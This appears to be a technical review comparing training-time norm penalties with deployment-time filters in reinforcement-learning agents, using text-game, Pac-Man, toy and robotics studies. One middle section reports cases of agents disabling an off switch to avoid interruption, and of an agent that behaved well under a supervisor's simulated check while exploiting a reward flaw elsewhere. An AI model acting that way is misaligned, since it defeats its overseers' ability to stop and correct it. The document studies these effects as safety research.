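The task was a tiny version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid, with 11 food pellets, one ghost that moved at random and one power pellet that made the ghost edible. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, eating the ghost added 200 and each time step subtracted 1. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and further rules established that eating a ghost counted as eating a person, which was not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

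| Role of the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Punishment in training | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Deployment-only filter | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter alone eliminated the violations but lowered the score by 94%. Punishment alone removed 83% of the violations and lowered the score by only 8 points. The agent trained with punishment ate about 0.7 fewer ghosts per game, which lowered its score by 142 points, but it won an additional 13.5% of its games. Since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, the extra wins added about 135 points, nearly as many as it lost by eating fewer ghosts.

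The filtered agent lost about 170 points because it could no longer eat ghosts, and roughly 219 more because it won fewer games. It had learned to play in games where it could eat ghosts, and the filter interrupted plans that depended on eating them. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that detects that a road is private only when it arrives there, and has to turn back. With that information earlier, the car would have chosen another route.

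This study also addresses the problem of unequal strength. It trained two kinds of agent with punishments. One weighed the norm against the task. The other always put the norm first, so the size of the punishment did not affect how it ranked actions. Both learned the same policy and still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. A stronger punishment would therefore not have helped the agent that put the norm first. Adding the filter removed nearly all of the remaining violations, so a permitted move must usually have been available at the last moment. The violations most likely occurred because the agent had not finished learning which moves to avoid.

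Combining the training penalty with the filter gave the best result in every column except ghosts eaten, where the combination had one ghost in 1,000 games and the filter alone had none. Pac-Man ran into that ghost at the moment it ate the power pellet. The filter no longer hurt performance, because the agent had already learned to avoid most of the moves that the filter would block.

Each agent kept a table of values instead of using a neural network, and the supervisor applied one norm without a classifier's errors. A learned norm model would wrongly block some harmless moves and miss some ghosts. Neufeld also didn't train an agent with the filter on, whereas the Jiminy Cricket agents trained that way and kept their completion rate. This suggests that much of the performance lost to the filter in Pac-Man came from adding it after training, but the games and agents differ too much to be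 sure.

### What researchers have tried since

Li and colleagues also used Jiminy Cricket, to test a self-adjusting training penalty based on predicted future violations. They compared it with the CMPS filter on *Zork I*, *Seastalker* and *Witness*, using true labels for both. The filter had a fixed strength of 5 or 10, and the penalty started at 5 or 10. The filtered agent's immorality differed greatly between the two strengths, while the penalized agent's was similar from either starting value.

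A filter of 5 divides the odds of a violation by about 150 when the actions are otherwise equal. If moving from 5 to 10 still changes the result, the Jiminy Cricket comparison between a penalty of 0.5 and a filter of 10 must partly reflect their difference in strength. Li and colleagues attribute their method's steadiness to its adaptive penalty, but the penalty adapted very slowly. The step size was 0.0001, so over 15,000 training steps the penalty could move by only about 1.5 if predicted violations exceeded the limit by one at every step. The agents that started with penalties of 5 and 10 may well have finished with quite different penalties and still behaved alike, which would mean that both penalties were large enough.

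Li and colleagues' experiment can't show which placement works better, because the agents also used different learning algorithms. They write that they wanted to compare the methods' sensitivity to settings, not to compare the methods directly. The additions to GALAD did use the same agent and the same norm model, but the penalty also applied to harmless commands.

Other researchers have combined the two approaches. *Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, 2023) reports better task performance and less immoral behavior than earlier methods in various Jiminy Cricket games. *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* (Shi, 2025) describes the method. In training, the agent learns to imitate its best past playthroughs under an objective that includes morality. When it acts, it combines a task policy with a separate moral policy. Because morality enters both the training objective and the choice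 of action, the improvement can't be credited to either one. A later version of the method infers individual users' values from a small amount of feedback.

Sagar's *Patronus*, a July 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, doesn't settle the matter either, because none of the agents in its experiments learned from a norm penalty. Its method changes Q-values and leaves the reward alone, although Sagar once describes it as "reward shaping". The thesis is more useful as a second test of how the CMPS filter affects task completion. On five Jiminy Cricket games, the agent without a norm model completed 6.55% and the CMPS agent 5.00%. In the original results for the same five games, the filter had raised average completion from 6.2% to 6.9%.

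CMPS also did not reduce wrongdoing relative to progress in the new runs. The CMPS agent had a vice score of 0.10 for each percentage point completed, compared with 0.09 for the agent without a norm model. Sagar's filter, with equal weight on all five moral dimensions, scored 0.03 and completed 6.29%. That comparison is biased toward Sagar's filter because the same labels guided the agent and graded it, much as in the true-label experiments of 2021. A language model produced those labels, and when Sagar checked 150 by hand, 71% were fully correct. The new runs were also shorter, at no more than 10,000 steps. They are a reason to doubt that an agent can use the CMPS filter without losing progress, but not a precise estimate of the loss.

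### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies varied only where the norm model's verdict is used. An experiment that did so would use one fixed norm model, one learning algorithm and one set of games. Some agents would train with no norm model, some with a norm penalty and some with the filter on. The researchers would then test agents from the first two groups with and without a filter added only at deployment.

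Each method would need to be tested at a range of strengths, since a single setting can make either one look better. For Jiminy Cricket, this would mean testing both penalties and filters at 0.5, 10 and several values between. Plotting the remaining violations against task reward would then give a curve for each method. If one method had fewer violations at every level of reward, it would be better for those games and that norm model. If the curves crossed, the choice would depend on how much reward the designer was willing to lose.

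The test should count violations using human labels rather than the norm model's outputs. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to exploit the norm model would look well behaved. A second set of runs with true labels in place of the norm model would separate the effect of when the model is used, in training or at decision time, from the effect of its errors.

MACHIAVELLI would suit this experiment better than Jiminy Cricket because its agents score enough points for a drop to be measurable. Mujtaba and colleagues have already trained agents and classifiers on it, but they did not include a norm penalty among the training-time methods they compared. Ten games, five strengths and five repetitions would require training 250 agents with a penalty, 250 with the filter on and 50 with no norm model. The total would be 550 training runs of several hours each, or 1,050 with the true-label versions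 included.

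## What the policy learns under each arrangement

Violation counts measure what an agent did in a test, but not what its policy learned, which determines how it acts in situations the test left out. When a game has only one decision, a filter can exactly reproduce the effect of a norm penalty. In longer games it usually can't, because training with penalties also makes the policy's earlier choices depend on later penalties.

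### One decision

Suppose each game consists of a single choice, and the designer doesn't want training to move the agent too far from a starting policy π₀, such as a pretrained language model. A common way to write this goal is to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the agent's own choices. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and β sets how heavily changes are penalized.

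The best policy under this objective has a simple form, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines. Adding a little probability to action a changes the objective at the rate R(a) − β · (log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1), where R(a) is the action's reward. At the optimum this rate has to be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives

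π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

Now train one agent on the task reward r and another on r − λf, where f is the norm model's score. The formula gives

π_penalized(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((r(a) − λf(a))/β) ∝ π_task(a) · exp(−λf(a)/β).

The penalized policy is the task-trained policy with each probability multiplied by exp(−λf/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. A filter can make the same adjustment when the agent acts, even if the agent was trained without a penalty. Suppose the task-trained agent commits a violation 90% of the time, and f is 1 for the violation and 0 for the alternative. If λ is twice β, both methods reduce the violation rate to 55%. If λ is five times β, both reduce it to 6%.

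The Jiminy Cricket filter has this form, because subtracting λ from an action's Q-value before the softmax multiplies the action's weight by e^−λ. The mixing rule of Mujtaba and colleagues does not have it, because it averages two sets of probabilities instead of multiplying them. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) also treats methods that adjust a model's outputs during use as a kind of reward maximization.

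Errors in the norm model's scores also have the same effect in both cases, so a harmless action with a high score loses the same share of its probability. However, the penalized agent's weights already include this change, while the filtered agent has to run the norm model whenever it acts.

### Several decisions

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that in a longer game the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(Q(s, a)/β). The Q-value replaces the immediate reward and includes any penalties the agent will incur later.

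Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how an old policy has to change when its reward changes. For a norm penalty, and an environment in which each action leads to one certain next situation s′, the new policy is proportional to π_task(a) · exp(K(s, a)/β), where

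K(s, a) = −λf(s, a) + γβ · log Σ π_task(a′) · exp(K(s′, a′)/β)

and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A filter that consults only the norm model has the first term. The second carries later penalties back to the present choice, and it vanishes when the game ends after one decision.

Suppose an unflagged step leads to the scene from the earlier example, where the task-trained agent commits the violation 90% of the time and the game then ends. With λ again twice β and no discounting, the sum is 0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1, or about 0.22. Penalized training therefore multiplies the weight of that first step by about 0.22, while the filter leaves it unchanged.

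A filter that used K in place of f would reproduce the penalized policy exactly. But an agent has to learn K from play in the particular game, as it does with Li and colleagues' network M. Unlike M, K accounts for how the agent's choices change once violations are penalized. Adamczyk and colleagues show that a designer can learn K from recordings of earlier play by relabeling the rewards, without running the agent again.

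Adding up separately trained values has the same problem. If one agent learns Q-values for the task and another learns them for the norm, each set assumes that the agent will pursue only that goal from then on. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the sum is exact for one-step problems and predicts that it will get worse when a robot has to plan far ahead. Keane and colleagues avoid the problem by updating every component toward the same next action.

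A designer can also add the penalty after task training, by continuing to train the finished policy. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't require the original task reward. If the finished policy is optimal for an entropy-regularized objective, which rewards some variety in the agent's choices, it can be trained further on the penalty alone, with a KL term that keeps it close to its old behavior. This is equivalent to training on the sum of the task reward and the penalty, provided the regularization strength is the same in both stages. Real policies are seldom exactly optimal, so in practice the match is approximate.

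The tie to the old policy is essential because an agent can learn only what to avoid from a penalty. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this on a simulated lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground altogether, while one that learned from the same stops but remained tied to its earlier policy was able to land.

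### A pharmacy with a back door

In a small invented game that illustrates the differences, an agent needs medicine. On the street it can queue at the pharmacy, which earns 6 points and ends the game, or go to the back door, which earns nothing. At the back door it can force the lock for 10 points, or walk back and join the queue, which has grown, for 2 points. Either action ends the game. The norm model flags only forcing the lock. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

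| Arrangement | Learned value of forcing the lock | Learned value of going to the back door | What the agent does | Task points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 10 | 10 | Forces the lock | 10 |
| Penalty of 5 | 5 | 5 | Queues | 6 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | 2 | Queues | 6 |
| Deployment-only ban | 10 | 10 | Goes to the back door, then walks back | 2 |
| Ban kept on in training | Never learned | 2 | Queues | 6 |

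Any penalty above 4 makes the agent queue, since forcing the lock is then worth less than 6. But if a game starts at the back door, the alternative is worth only 2, so the agent still forces the lock unless the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 5, the agent learns that going to the back door is worth less than queueing, but it still forces the lock when it starts there.

If every game started on the street, a tester would find zero violations under both penalties. To tell the two policies apart, the tester has to start some games at the back door or close the pharmacy's front entrance.

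Even a very large penalty doesn't rule out going to the back door. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an agent avoiding interventions must also avoid any action that leads to situations where an intervention is unavoidable, even if the action itself draws none. Here the agent can always walk back, so it stays away from the back door only because walking back yields 2, less than the 6 it can get otherwise. If walking back yielded 7, the agent would go to the back door and then walk back.

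A designer also can't identify the norm from a single Q-value because, as Keane and colleagues point out, the value doesn't show how much each part of the reward contributed. With a penalty of 5, going to the back door has the same value as an honest errand worth 5 points.

Under the deployment-only ban, the agent scores 4 points less than it would by queuing, because its policy still assigns the back door a value of 10. If the designer lifts the ban, the agent breaks in during the next game. While the ban is on, such an agent may keep trying the blocked action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of control systems in which a policy that did not account for its filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions, so the system kept switching between the policy's actions and the filter's.

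With the ban kept on in training, the agent learns the value of the back door from what it did there, which was always to walk back. It therefore queues, as the penalized agents do. But it never learns the value of forcing the lock. In a table of values, that entry stays at its starting number, while a neural network estimates it from what it learned about other actions. If the ban is gone and a game starts at the back door, whether the agent breaks in depends on this untested estimate.

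The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained without a filter and given one afterward "may never internalize safety", while a policy trained under a filter may rely on it. The book's third option is to let the policy learn from the filter's corrections, as a correction penalty does.

### What the agent records when the filter steps in

The last row of the table depends on whether the learning algorithm attaches the outcome to the agent's proposed action or to the action the filter replaced it with. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways of doing this. Suppose the agent at the back door proposes forcing the lock, and the filter makes it walk back instead, which earns 2 points. Suppose also that the agent sometimes proposes walking back itself, and that any correction penalty is 1 point.

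| What the algorithm records | Value of forcing the lock | Value of walking back |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 2 | 2 |
| The proposed action, with a correction penalty | 1 | 2 |
| The executed action | Never updated | 2 |
| The proposed action with the penalty, and the executed action | 1 | 2 |

The equal values in the first row are an example of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. The convergence theorem of Oh and colleagues depends on this kind of record, in which each proposal earns the reward of whatever action the filter lets through. The theorem holds even if the policy keeps proposing break-ins, because the same filter always replaces them.

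Only the two records with a penalty make the agent reliably prefer walking back, because they give the break-in a value of 1, although it would actually yield 10. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding such a penalty also improved training in their tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone.

The learning algorithm limits the choice of which action to record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from the executed action, since otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. Q-learning can do this because it can learn from actions that its own policy didn't choose. PPO and similar algorithms need samples from the current policy, so they must store the proposed action, according to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. A language-model agent trained with PPO under a filter will usually be in one of the first two rows.

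### Why some algorithms ignore a filter

The learning rule matters as much as the record. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the action a policy picks is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one ingredient, the probability

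P_A(a | π, s)

that action a takes place in situation s when the agent's policy is π. A norm filter is one example, and so are a human who takes over the controls and a damaged robot arm. The probability may depend on the whole policy, which covers a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

The common learning methods all aim at the same best policy unless something modifies the agent's actions, in which case they aim at different ones. A slightly different version of the pharmacy's filter illustrates this. When the agent reaches for the lock, this filter lets one attempt in a hundred through and otherwise sends the agent home with nothing.

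Q-learning values the back door by the best action available there. From the rare successes, the agent learns that forcing the lock earns 10 points, so it values the back door at 10 and goes there in every game. It scores nothing in 99 games out of 100 and averages 0.1 points. The update takes the maximum over all actions and has no term for the filter, so the agent learns the policy that would be best if the filter didn't exist.

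Sarsa is a related algorithm that uses the agent's next action instead of the best one. Under a filter, "the next action" can mean two things. One version, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, uses the action the policy would choose. Since the policy would force the lock, the back door is again worth 10, and the agent makes the same mistake as with Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place. The agent nearly always went home, so the back door is worth about 0.1 and the agent queues. But the rule accounts for the filter only at later steps. If a game starts at the back door, the agent reaches for the lock, because the rule values the current action as though the filter would allow it.

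Direct reward search, such as an evolution strategy, adapts fully to the filter. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that score higher, without estimating the value of single actions. Given games with both starting places, it finds the policy that queues when a game starts on the street and walks back when a game starts at the back door.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Q-learning ignores the filter because it has a built-in assumption that the agent's next action will be the best one and that nothing will modify it. Leike and colleagues had earlier suspected that algorithms that learn from their own current policy differ in this respect from those that can learn from other behavior. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns from its own policy and still ignores the filter.

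### The condition that every action be tried

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the agent to carry out every action in every situation infinitely many times. The agent's own exploration can't guarantee this, because the filter determines which actions are carried out. Empirical Sarsa also needs a consistent solution to exist, and Langlois and Everitt construct a case that has none.

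A hard ban breaks the theorem's condition, so the theorem no longer applies. In the original pharmacy game, where the filter makes the agent walk back, a banned break-in never takes place, so Q-learning never corrects the break-in's starting value. The learned policy then depends on that value. If it is 20, the maximum at the back door is 20, and the agent keeps going there every game. If it is 0, the maximum is the 2 points for walking back, and the agent queues. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to take the maximum over permitted actions only, so that the back door is worth 2 whatever the starting value.

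A strong filter can nearly break the condition even if it forbids nothing outright. The filter in the Jiminy Cricket experiments divided the odds of a flagged command by about 22,000, and training lasted at most 15,000 steps. If an agent had chosen at every step between a flagged command and a harmless one of equal value, it would have tried the flagged one less than once on average. These agents probably never learned how much reward most flagged violations bring, so the result that filters don't affect what Q-learning learns may not apply to them.

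### Avoiding the filter's effects and avoiding the filter

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in two small grid games designed by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent's route to a goal passes a square where a supervisor may stop the agent for the rest of the game, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the route. Drinking it earns the agent a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace nine out of ten of the agent's own.

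| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A method that takes the filter into account will avoid the pharmacy's back door, but it will also disable an off switch if it can, since both moves lead to situations where the agent gets more reward without interference. A method that ignores the filter has no incentive to evade it and keeps running into it. This pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a filter on in training to teach foresight. The only exception was that Virtual Sarsa wavered on the off switch late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a learning rate that never decreased.

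Designers have some control over this because they can choose which action the agent records. If the agent in the whisky game records the action it intended, the drunken stumbling becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the action that took place, Q-learning ignores the effect. A designer could record intended actions for hazards that the agent should plan around and executed actions for human interruptions that it shouldn't resist. Recording intended actions works only if the modification depends on the policy's probabilities in the current situation and not on the policy as a whole.

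In another test, a supervisor checked the agent's conduct in a simulation before letting it act. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward outside the simulation. The supervisor kept catching the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents, which Langlois and Everitt consider arguably preferable because being caught brings the flawed reward to the supervisor's attention.

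The theory does not cover policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which researchers often use to train language models. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest of these, on a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification favored whichever actions the policy considered least likely. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged 0.55 points. Q-learning put all its probability on the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor adapted to it. They left a precise account for later work.

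### When a penalty spreads too far

Norm penalties avoid these complications because the action the agent chooses is the one that happens. But a neural network shares weights across situations, so penalizing an action in one situation can also make the agent less likely to take it in another.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied this effect with actions that are useless in most places. In the game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent that starts in a corridor tries it, gains nothing, and learns to try it less. The staircase looks similar enough to the corridor that the lower probability carries over, and by the time the agent first reaches the stairs, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

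Their theorem puts a bound on the effect. For an agent with n actions that start out equally likely, the probability of the action in a place the agent has not yet visited is at most

e^−K / n

after training elsewhere, where K adds up the suppression from every training step so far. It holds under two conditions. The action has to be worse than some valid alternative wherever the agent has been, and the network's internal description of the new place has to overlap with its descriptions of the old ones.

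Craftax has 43 actions, so the probability of "descend" started at about 0.023. On staircases, it fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a simpler game, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. In agents trained with a mask, which removes invalid actions from the choice, both actions kept probabilities between about 0.5 and 1 where they were valid.

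The agents relearned the suppressed action once they had found enough staircases. With the strongest of three network designs, they finished with a Craftax score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied guarantees a minimum probability for the action, but that minimum can be extremely low. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a variety bonus weighted at 0.1, it is e⁻¹⁰⁰.

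None of these experiments involved a norm, but a norm penalty could plausibly have the same effect. An agent penalized for forcing the pharmacy's lock may become reluctant to force the lock of a burning house. A penalty for taking a stranger's wallet may make it less likely to take a lamp that it needs. The norm model's false alarms would add to this, since each one makes the agent less likely to take a harmless action, and that reluctance spreads in the same way. Something similar may have happened to the language models of Tennant and colleagues, which cooperated in general during training although their reward penalized only defecting against a cooperator.

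An invalid action gains the agent nothing, but a norm violation often benefits it, so the theorem's first condition depends on the size of the penalty. At the pharmacy's back door, forcing the lock is still worth more than walking back with a penalty of 5, so training there doesn't suppress it, but a penalty of 9 does. A penalty large enough to stop the agent from forcing the lock can therefore also spread to harmless cases. Designers also rely on this spread to apply a norm in new situations. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the network can distinguish a forbidden case from a permitted one that resembles it.

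A hard ban during training avoids the suppression because the agent never takes a banned action, so the action never lowers any probability. But the network then gets no signal about where the action is appropriate. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with such a ban, called a mask, and the agents failed once it was removed. The network's internal representations of states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't remained very similar, with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

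Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy was to keep the mask and also train the network to predict which actions are valid. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4. It also raised the Craftax score from 45.6 to 48.8 with the strongest network design, but the score fell slightly with the other two. The equivalent for norms would be to train the policy network to predict the norm model's verdict on every available action, including those the filter blocks. This would encourage the network to represent what distinguishes a burning house from a locked pharmacy, provided that the norm model can distinguish them. Zabounidis and colleagues trained on exact labels and expect noisy labels to make the predictions worse. A learned norm model could supply only noisy labels.

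## What remains when the norm model is removed or replaced

Designers have reasons to stop running a norm model, because it uses computation at every step and because norms change. The effect depends on whether the agent is still learning. A frozen policy keeps whatever it learned while the norm model was present. An agent that keeps training for task reward alone can learn that violating norms earns more reward. If the designer installs a norm model with different norms, the policy may still retain behavior that suited the old one.

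### Removing a mask from a frozen policy

The cleanest removal test involves no norms. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents with PPO to gather resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. At each step the agent picks a square and gives an order to the unit there. Most squares hold no unit the agent can command, so most choices are invalid and waste the step. A random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.3% on a 24×24 map. The agent earns 1 point when a worker picks up a resource and another when the worker brings it to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

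Some agents trained with a mask that removed invalid squares from the choice. Others trained without one and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid choice. Huang and Ontañón then tested the masked agents with the mask off. The table gives averages over four training runs:

| Map | Points with the mask | Points with the mask removed | Invalid choices per game with the mask removed | Points after training with a penalty of 0.01 |
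|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

On the 10×10 map, the agent without its mask wasted well over half of its steps and still earned about two thirds of the points. On the same map, a penalty of 1 eliminated invalid choices, but the agent earned nothing because the penalty discouraged it from exploring.

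A four-action example from the paper shows why the mask teaches so little about the actions it hides. Suppose the policy gives every action a raw score of 1, so each has a probability of 25%. The agent takes the first action and earns 1 point. Without a mask, the learning rule changes the four scores in proportion to

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

Now let the mask hide the third action by replacing its score with a huge negative number. The other three actions have a probability of 33% each, and the change becomes

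(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The third score does not change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy, so the agent learns its task properly. But training improves only the policy and mask together.

The policy's behavior without the mask then depends on how far training has moved the other scores. If training ends with scores of 3, 0, 1 and 0 and the third action is masked, the agent takes the first action 91% of the time. Without the mask, it takes the third action 11% of the time, down from the original 25% only because a permitted action has overtaken it. If the mask leaves only one permitted action, that action already has a probability of 1, so every score update is zero and the agent learns nothing from the choice. An agent that started with equal scores at the pharmacy's back door would therefore break in half the time once the ban was removed.

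A designer could apply the unmasked update while the mask still restricts the agent's choices. Rewarding an action would then also lower the probability of the masked actions, so the policy might keep more of the restriction once the mask is removed. Huang and Ontañón tried this update and found that it made the policy change much more abruptly during training, but they didn't test those agents without the mask.

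The comparison between invalid choices and norm violations has limits. An invalid choice wastes a step, but 129 norm violations in a game could mean 129 injured characters. The poor results for penalties on invalid choices are also weak evidence about norm penalties. On the 10×10 map, about 98% of random choices were invalid, so an agent early in training lost points for almost everything it tried. Norm violations are a much smaller share of what an agent can do, and in the Jiminy Cricket experiments the norm penalty did not reduce completion. Finally, norm violations often earn reward, which invalid choices never do. This difference matters mainly once the policy is no longer frozen and learning resumes.

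### Agents that depend on their filters

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds filters called shields from formal safety rules. It concludes that a shield that replaces proposed actions has to stay on after learning, even if the agent was punished for each blocked proposal, because nothing guarantees that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about newer methods, whose guarantee covers the filtered action but not the policy alone.

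A policy without a guarantee may still behave well, so the size of the problem is a matter for experiment. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested each with its filter on and off. One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another without breaking a speed limit that tightened as it approached. These are the success rates of agents that trained with PPO and one of the four filters:

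| Task | Correction penalty in training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The correction penalty, which lowers the agent's reward whenever the filter corrects its action, prevented dependence on the filter in three dimensions. In two dimensions it narrowed the gap between performance with and without the filter from 58 percentage points to 27, partly because the penalized agents did worse with the filter on. The penalty was small, 0.001 points per step compared with 1 point for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to later work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also think correction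 penalties can reduce dependence but can't guarantee safe actions.

Random starting values strongly affected whether agents with otherwise identical settings came to depend on the filter, so a designer can't infer from one successful removal that the next agent will work without it. Agents depended less on filters that intervened only at the last moment, by handing control to a backup, than on filters that made small corrections earlier, probably because late intervention let the agents explore more for themselves.

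The most reliable agents had trained with an ordinary penalty for violations and no filter, and they performed consistently with and without a filter. This is good evidence that a policy retains more of the norms when trained with a penalty than with a filter, although the agents had to violate the norms during training to learn them.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain why agents can depend so heavily on a filter and how to prevent it. They trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other, while a central filter corrected all the robots' actions. There is good reason to remove the filter, because for 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds of every 50-millisecond step, while a trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

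They trained teams of three robots in five ways and tested the policies without the filter. They also gave the same policies to teams of 16 without further training:

| Training | Games with a collision, 3 robots | Games with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm under the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |
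| Standard algorithm plus copying the filter | 0% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions plus copying the filter | 0% | 7.0% |

When the filter replaced an unsafe action, the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, credited the unsafe action with the replacement's good results. When the agents learned only from actions the robots carried out, collisions fell from 98.3% to 8.0%. The remaining collisions happened because the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so the policy had no experience of escaping one.

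Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial near-collisions without moving any robots, recorded what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to copy it. In their main tests, policies trained this way that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 games. Copying alone was the safest method with 16 robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when they also learned from reward.

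A rival method that relied on a correction penalty and a reward for keeping clear of hazards worked well for a single robot. With three robots that had momentum, it caused collisions in 23% to 67% of games. In crowded arenas its robots also reached few of their goals, because every route passed close to a hazard and the reward discouraged that.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy that imperfectly copies the filter can violate the constraints. If the policy's action differs from the filter's by a distance e, it violates the constraint for an obstacle by at most e, and the constraint between two robots by at most √2 · e, plus any violation in the filter's own answer. For robots that respond instantly, small errors don't build up over time. The limit on collision probability holds only if the artificial situations cover those the policy will meet.

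A designer could copy a norm filter into a text-game agent in a similar way. The norm model would judge every option in thousands of invented scenes, and the policy would learn to match the filtered choices. The proof wouldn't carry over directly. A robot that turns slightly too late may still miss the wall, but an agent that differs from the filter on one command may stab someone. The policy would also copy the norm model's mistakes and keep them after the norm model was removed.

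### When learning continues

Removing a norm penalty does not change the policy at first. The learning rule returns to the task reward, but it corrects the estimated value of a violation only when the agent commits one. A strong norm can therefore last a long time and then disappear quickly.

In the earlier superhero game, beating the informant was worth 1 point and the peaceful alternative 0.9. After training with a penalty of 10, the beating has a Q-value of −9, and an agent that samples from a softmax chooses it about once in 20,000 games. Suppose the designer removes the penalty and each new experience moves a Q-value a tenth of the way toward its target. The first beating occurs after about 20,000 games on average. It raises the Q-value to −8, which makes the next beating nearly three times as likely. The next ten beatings occur over about 13,000 games, and soon the agent beats the informant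 in about half its games.

If a ban during training had prevented the agent from ever beating the informant, the Q-value for the beating would still be at its starting value. If that value were 0, the agent would choose the beating 29% of the time from the first game without the ban. The effect of a weak penalty wouldn't last either. After training with a penalty of 0.5, the agent still chooses violence 40% of the time, so it would relearn the full reward within a few dozen games once the penalty was removed.

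A neural network can lose a norm even while the penalty remains. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play the video game Pong for about four hours and stopped its paddle from entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone, and the agent received a penalty for each one. Saunders and colleagues counted the attempts, since each would have been a violation without the block:

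| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always took the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

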